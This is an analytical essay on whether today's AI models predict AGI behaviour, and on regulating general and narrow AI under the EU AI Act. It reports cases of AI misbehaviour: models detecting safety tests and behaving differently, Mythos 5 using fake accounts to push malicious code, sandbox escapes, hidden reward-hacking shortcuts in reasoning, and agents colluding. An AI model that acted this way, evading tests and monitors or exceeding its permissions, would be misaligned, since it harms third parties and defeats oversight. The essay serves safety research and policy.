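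Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) explicitly assumes that general AI abilities will not jump suddenly while the resources behind them, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. The stated reason is that AI progress so far has not looked that discontinuous. The company's plan depends on this assumption. If AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human workers, developers would almost certainly have missed some major problem. With smaller steps, they can test their methods on each new system and prepare only for the next few.

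This kind of continuity doesn't guarantee slow progress. If AI systems take over AI research, the research effort could grow very quickly, and a hundred small steps might fit into a few months. The assumption also covers only what systems can do, so their behaviour could still change abruptly, for instance if a misaligned AI waited to act until it was likely to win.

Tests of ability can miss an abrupt change too. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. But he expects someone eventually to find a way around these models' remaining weaknesses, and he isn't convinced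 that such tests would detect the resulting jump in ability in advance.

Companies already rely on continuity when they judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from experience with the company's earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its newer ones. The report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The earlier experience was useful but had made Anthropic slightly too confident. The following month, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

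### "Nearly no data"

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, rejected the use of current systems to predict how AGI will behave in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He argued that the classic fears were only about systems that, like people, can model the world and quietly plan how to change it. Researchers who studied the language models of the time found no sign of such planning. Optimists concluded that AGI would not scheme either, while Ruthenis took the finding to mean that language models were not on the way to AGI.

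He compared the optimists to someone who studies the computer-controlled opponents in an old shooting game and then claims to know how a language model works. Both are called AI, but the game's programmers wrote the opponents' rules by hand, and findings about them don't apply to a language model.

Ruthenis worried most about a change that nobody would notice. Suppose a researcher correctly concludes that the present kind of AI is safe because it can't make hidden plans. Later she finds a small design change that removes an annoying limitation. She assumes the result is still safe because she sees it as a language model with a minor adjustment, but the limitation was what had made it safe.

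He also predicted that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without their becoming dangerous agents, but that such models would never make great scientific discoveries by themselves. This prediction has held up badly, since GPT-6 Astra does research mathematics and the July agents spent days planning how to deceive a scorer. Ruthenis could reply that he was assuming the training methods of 2023, and that developers have since added much more reinforcement learning on long tasks, the sort of change he warned about. But that defence undermines the claim in his title. If current systems have acquired some of the planning ability he had in mind, experiments on them are relevant by his own standard. In March 2025 he still held his main prediction, writing in *A Bear Case* that he didn't expect language models to lead to AGI.

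A reviewer of his essay accepted that findings about one kind of AI don't necessarily apply to another, just as conclusions about Deep Blue don't carry over to Google's Gemini. But the reviewer thought the phrase "nearly no data" was unfair. Simple, general training methods now produce systems that do well at many different kinds of tasks, so those systems probably share some important mechanisms with the human brain. A model that learns to predict text written by people who have plans might also learn to plan.

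The same reviewer warned optimists that the theories that predict catastrophe also predict that today's models will be fairly well behaved. Suppose a researcher thinks an optimistic theory and a pessimistic one are equally likely. Under the optimistic theory, there was a 95% chance that current models would behave about as well as they do, and under the pessimistic one, 90%. Seeing how the models behave should raise her confidence in the optimistic theory from 50% to only about 51%. To learn more, she needs observations on which the theories' predictions differ more.

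### Four reasons to distrust a good record

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who joined Anthropic in 2025, gave four reasons why good behaviour may be misleading in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). Each has a nickname:

| Nickname | The difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Lance Armstrong | The cyclist passed drug tests for years while doping. An AI that stops misbehaving in tests may only have learned not to get caught. |
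| King Lear | Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. An AI may behave well while people are in control and differently once it has power. |
| Lab mice | Medical researchers can't study a disease in animals that never get it. Weak AIs may lack the abilities that would make strong ones dangerous. |
| First contact | An AI far beyond human ability may act in ways that nobody can anticipate, like visitors from another planet. |

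The lab-mice problem, which is that weaker systems may lack the abilities that make stronger ones dangerous, has eased since 2022. Models can now plan, cooperate and falsify records, and researchers can study them doing it. But the same abilities have worsened the Lance Armstrong problem, which is that a model may appear safe only because it hides its bad behavior. When a model can deceive, its results on every test not designed to study deception are less reliable.

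Better tests could in principle solve the Armstrong problem, as better drug tests did in cycling, but they can't fully solve the Lear problem, because a safe test never gives an AI real power. This is why a first critical try would be so hard to rehearse. Karnofsky did not think the difficulties were hopeless, and in a companion essay, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he suggested that people might examine the inside of an AI, limit what it can do or use other AIs to check it.

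### When a system recognises the test

Ordinary software also behaves differently in use than in tests. An online shop may pass every test with ten customers and crash with 10,000. The extra customers cause the crash, so testers can reproduce it by simulating 10,000 customers. They can name them Test User 1 to Test User 10,000 without affecting the result.

Those names would be a clue to a language model that it is being tested. Any difference between a test and real use can now matter, even one unrelated to the task. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns software developers that unrealistic data or inconsistent replies from a tool can reveal a test. Developers can remove the clues they know about, but a model may rely on others because, unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, it can infer what gives a test away.

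The loss of information can be large. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous goal. Their tests would expose the goal unless the model recognised them as tests, and a model without such a goal always passes. If the model can't recognise the tests, a pass rules out a hidden dangerous goal. If it has a 50% chance of recognising them, a pass lowers the probability of such a goal only to about 5%. If it has a 90% chance, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%.

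A model that suspects a test may also behave worse. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the task. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was running the test, then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

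Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model could tell that nobody would get hurt. They are right, because a model that can convince itself that real people are simulated will be dangerous outside simulations too.

One response is to aim for evaluation invariance, cheema's (2026) term in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for a model acting the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Developers would then not need to disguise their tests. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution, the document describing how it wants Claude to behave.

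Invariance is hard to verify, though. Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't could mislead, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion are probably also the strangest and most tempting ones. A fairer comparison would repeat one scenario and change only whether the model believes it is being tested. Researchers might do this by weakening the internal activity associated with being tested, much as Wang and colleagues weakened the toxic persona in GPT-4o. They would still have to show that this changed only the belief.

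### Did Claude improve, or did it notice the test?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that it was less inclined than its predecessors to break out of its test environment. In deliberately weakened sandboxes, it used login details or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

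The improvement may have occurred because training taught the model to respect boundaries, or because the model detected that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over a similar improvement in tests based on the July incident.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 differed from Mythos 5 only in behaving perfectly whenever it recognised a test. To bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%, it would have to recognise roughly 92% of the scenarios. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, a different set of tests, researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. According to cheema, this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Under the same assumption, recognising 43% of the scenarios would have lowered the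 rate only to about 22%.

That suggests training was the main cause, but the 43% may be too low for the sandbox scenarios, which were a different test and perhaps easier to recognise as one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test. But a model can consider the possibility without acting on it, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

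*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of this sort, which gives a model a routine job in a flawed sandbox and puts something useful outside it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Siren covers more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of flawed sandbox. Mythos 5 used outside resources without justification in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%.

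Yet the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A model that was mainly trying to impress its testers would probably have stayed inside, so this is modest evidence that the improvement is real. However, a model might consider looking around harmless and be cautious only about what it does with what it finds.

Anthropic thinks examples and exercises about respecting boundaries may have helped, but it has not fully established the cause. Telling the models what kind of sandbox they were in, what was off limits, and when to stop and report a problem also cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%.

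If training did cause the improvement, the improvement is a success for the continuity approach, in which developers find a fault, change the training and see the next model do better. But these models were only a few months apart, and a fix that works from one to the next may not work on a much stronger system.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Monitoring is supposed to help where tests fail. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AIs can read it for signs of cheating. A developer can lose this source of evidence without realising it. In a small training run at Google that was not part of any product, for example, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

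According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Over the same comparison, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who counted only the words would have wrongly thought that the problem was disappearing.

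If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

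The accident is a small version of the scenario that worried Ruthenis, where developers change a system and don't notice that they have removed the basis for trusting it. It also supports his opponents, because Google learned the lesson from a small experiment that harmed nobody and can apply it to larger models. The engineers could discover the problem because they could compare the reasoning with the solutions. They would have had more trouble with a task whose solutions they couldn't check.

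Developers can also overlook an ability because nobody has invented a test for it. Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which could help a model hide its intentions. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

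### Which results would favour each side?

Successful forecasts would be the best evidence for continuity. Before training a new model, developers could use its predecessors to predict how often it will cheat, deceive or cross a boundary, and publish their forecast. They could then compare the forecast with the model's behaviour in tests and in records of real use. If forecasts proved accurate over several generations, and remedies developed on weaker models kept working on stronger ones, it would be very hard to defend the claim that current models provide almost no relevant data.

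The opposite view would gain support if a remedy worked on five models in a row and then suddenly failed on the sixth, or if a model that had passed every test did something in use that no weaker model had tried. It would gain even more support if researchers made a well-behaved model less aware of being tested and it then misbehaved as much as its predecessors.

The evidence is mixed. Clumsy deception has appeared before skilled deception, and reward hacking has persisted in systems from simulated boats to teams of agents. But results don't always transfer, even between models of the same period. Training on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o far more than GPT-4o mini, so a company that tested only the smaller model would have had little warning about the larger one.

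Bad behaviour in tests is also stronger evidence than good behaviour. When a model sabotages research or attacks a real developer, that shows training can produce such behaviour, whatever stronger systems turn out to be like. Good behaviour has several possible explanations, and their number grows as models become more capable. Developers can therefore learn more from today's models about which failures are possible than about whether they will happen.

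## Can narrow and general AI be kept apart in engineering and law?

If tests on today's models can't settle how stronger ones will behave, governments could forbid general systems or hold them to a much stricter standard than narrow ones. Either policy needs a way to tell the two apart. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker called making this distinction an open problem of fundamental importance, because they wanted zero failures from general AI but would tolerate some from narrow AI.

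The test of whether a system can switch domains without much redesign suits a finished product such as Deep Blue, but a regulator would have to apply it to projects before anyone knows what they will produce. Developers trained the first large language models on one narrow task, predicting the next word, and only afterwards found out how many other things the models could do. Redesign is also getting easier as AI improves at writing software, so a program that counts as narrow today might not in a few years, even if nobody has changed it.

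### Tools without autonomy

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought narrow AI could supply most of the benefits people want from AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, but sets the boundary differently. He describes AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In his view, nobody should build systems that combine high levels of all three until their makers can guarantee the systems are secure. He calls AI that stays a controllable instrument "Tool AI" and thinks it could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

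Aguirre's line would rule out fewer systems than Yampolskiy's. A chatbot that answers questions about history, law and cookery is general, but it can still be a tool if it doesn't act on its own. A program that predicts protein structures can be superhuman and still be a tool because it does nothing else.

However, all three properties come in degrees, so someone would have to choose the cut-offs. Autonomy is also easy to add later. A programmer can turn a chat model into an agent with a short program that carries out the model's suggestions on a computer and reports the results back to it. A ban on the combination would therefore have to cover some models that lack autonomy when they are released. GPT-6 Astra, which can work alone for hours, may already be close to the banned combination.

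### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposes a different way to get general abilities without a general agent. He describes a large collection of AI services that each perform a task. Some develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything people wanted, at a superhuman level. An agent would be one product among many, and no single system would need to run everything.

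Suppose a city wants a new bridge. One AI service proposes designs, another calculates the loads, a third looks for faults and a fourth estimates the cost. Engineers then choose a design. Every service might be better at its job than any human, but none of them is trying to get a bridge built.

Drexler allows the services to know about things outside their jobs. His example is translation, which improves when the translator knows more about the world. A system could know a lot about medicine, war and politics and still do nothing except translate French into English. The example separates the breadth of a system's knowledge from the breadth of its task, a distinction Yampolskiy's definition doesn't make.

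Narrow services might still behave like a general system once people connect them. If the design service sends its plans straight to a purchasing service, which sends orders to construction robots, the chain can carry out a project that no person approved. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs together produced a result that none of their owners wanted. The crash had no goal, so it is better evidence that connected systems can cause accidents than that they can become an agent. Drexler accepts that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study, and that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

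Drexler's main reply is that developers can limit each service's role, information and resources. If 100 services can all exchange messages, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to check. Letting each service send its work only to the next one in a line reduces the connections to 99, and people can inspect what passes through the important ones. Drexler also thinks that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt.

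The July attack on Hugging Face makes that last claim harder to accept. OpenAI had given each agent its own task, but many found a way to communicate and began cooperating. Drexler could fairly answer that these were general agents rather than specialised services, that OpenAI had trained them to work in teams, and that many of them faced the same problem. The attack is therefore weak evidence that a translator and a load calculator would conspire, but much stronger evidence that giving a general agent a small role does not confine it to that role, especially if its developers overlook a channel through which it can communicate.

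### A general model in a narrow job

Many products now use a general model for a narrow task. A tool that scores CVs for recruiters, for example, may run on a model that can also write malicious software. As with any narrow system, the supplier should check for errors in the task itself, such as rejecting good candidates. Because the model is general, the supplier should also check what a prompt injection in a CV could make it do.

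The instructions and software around a model can make a large difference, as OpenAI found when it tested its models with ChatGPT's standard setup. But they protect only the people who use the model with them, and the same model can run elsewhere without them. So it makes sense to have one standard for the product and another for the model, roughly as the European Union does.

### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

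The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one set of rules for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists these uses, which include sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit, and controlling safety equipment in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Suppliers of such systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. These duties apply whether the system is a simple classifier or contains the world's most capable model.

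Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, however customers use them. As the European Commission (2026) explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*, every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. Their duties include reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against intruders.

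The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, estimates that roughly 5 to 15 providers worldwide exceed this threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per adjustable number in the model for each piece of text. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 10 trillion pieces of text, would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would put it above, though its behaviour might hardly change.

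The threshold alone does not decide whether a model is classified as a systemic risk. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2025), a provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can change the threshold and consider a model's test results, size and number of users. It can also classify a model as a systemic risk after an alert from the Act's panel of independent experts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

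As of December 2026, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models are in force, but its rules for high-risk uses are not. A July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. A company that sells CV-sorting software therefore has another year to prepare, while the maker of the general-purpose model inside it already has to comply with the rules for those models.

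### Regulators and the escaped agents

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

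Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing login details it believed were within scope. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

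In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

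### Does the law cover a model that nobody has released?

The companies may be able to argue that the Act didn't apply. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed by Soares, describes the Act as product legislation, focused on when a company puts something on the market.

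The Commission told Soares that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had described this reading a year earlier, before the attack. But the duties may still apply only to models that become products, so it isn't clear whether they cover a model that never goes on sale.

Other lawyers have looked for ways to close this gap. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives four arguments for applying the Act to AI that a company uses only internally, and tests them against the Act's exceptions for research. One exception covers testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the agent escapes. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be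 Bound by It*, concludes that companies can't assume an internal model is outside the law. A small share of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. If that model was already on sale in Europe at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to use the research exceptions for those agents.

The wording gives the companies a serious argument, but excluding internal tests would defeat much of the Act's purpose. Developers often test their strongest models before release with some of the usual safeguards turned off, so that may be when an escape would do the most damage. Even if the Commission wins, its power to take a model off the market would be of little use here, because the research model was never on the market and OpenAI has already shut it down. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin who spoke to Soares, suggests that regulators could instead restrict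 a model's internet access until its maker fixes the problem.

Near misses pose another difficulty. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* observes that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no measurable harm. Regulators could learn from such incidents with the least harm done. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) similarly argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

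According to Huxiu, Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act of 2026 lists developing a model, as well as releasing one, as grounds for regulating a company. That makes it harder to argue that an unreleased model is exempt. But the main disclosure duties in the new American state laws still begin when a company deploys a model. The laws cover earlier work indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

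### What each line misses

Each way of separating dangerous systems from ordinary ones has gaps among both narrow and general systems:

| What the line depends on | A dangerous narrow system it could miss | A dangerous general system it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The use, as in the EU's high-risk list | Drug-design software that someone redirects towards poisons | A research model that attacks a company during a test |
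| The computing power used in training | The same drug-design software, which needs far less than 10²⁵ operations | A smaller model that learned from a larger one's answers |
| The abilities found in tests | A system with a dangerous skill that nobody thought to test | A model that hides what it can do |
| Autonomy combined with generality and intelligence, as Aguirre proposes | A missile-warning system that can launch a counter-attack | A chat model that a customer turns into an agent |
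| Release to customers | A trading program that a bank built for itself | A powerful model that its maker uses only internally |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, and a company can estimate it before training begins. But the total does not reflect how people run the finished model. Longer reasoning and additional copies do not count towards the 10²⁵ operations, though both seem to have contributed to the July attack.

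The list of uses handles ordinary narrow failures better, because a wrongly rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whatever software was responsible. But the list can't include uses that nobody foresaw, and the Act exempts military systems, so it would not cover a missile-warning system like the Soviet one.

Regulators could combine several criteria and apply the stricter standard to any system that meets at least one of them. They would miss fewer dangerous systems but burden more harmless ones. Some dangerous systems would still meet none of the criteria, which is one reason to invest in resilience too.

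Regulators could also look at what a system can access. A model that sorts CVs without an internet connection can do far less damage than the same model with administrator access to a company's servers. A standard based on access would reflect the danger better than one based on the model alone, but the company would have to reassess the system whenever it granted new permissions. Someone would also have to check that the limits were actually in place. Anthropic mistakenly believed that Claude's test environment had no internet connection, so a regulator who relied on the company's description would have put those tests in the wrong class.
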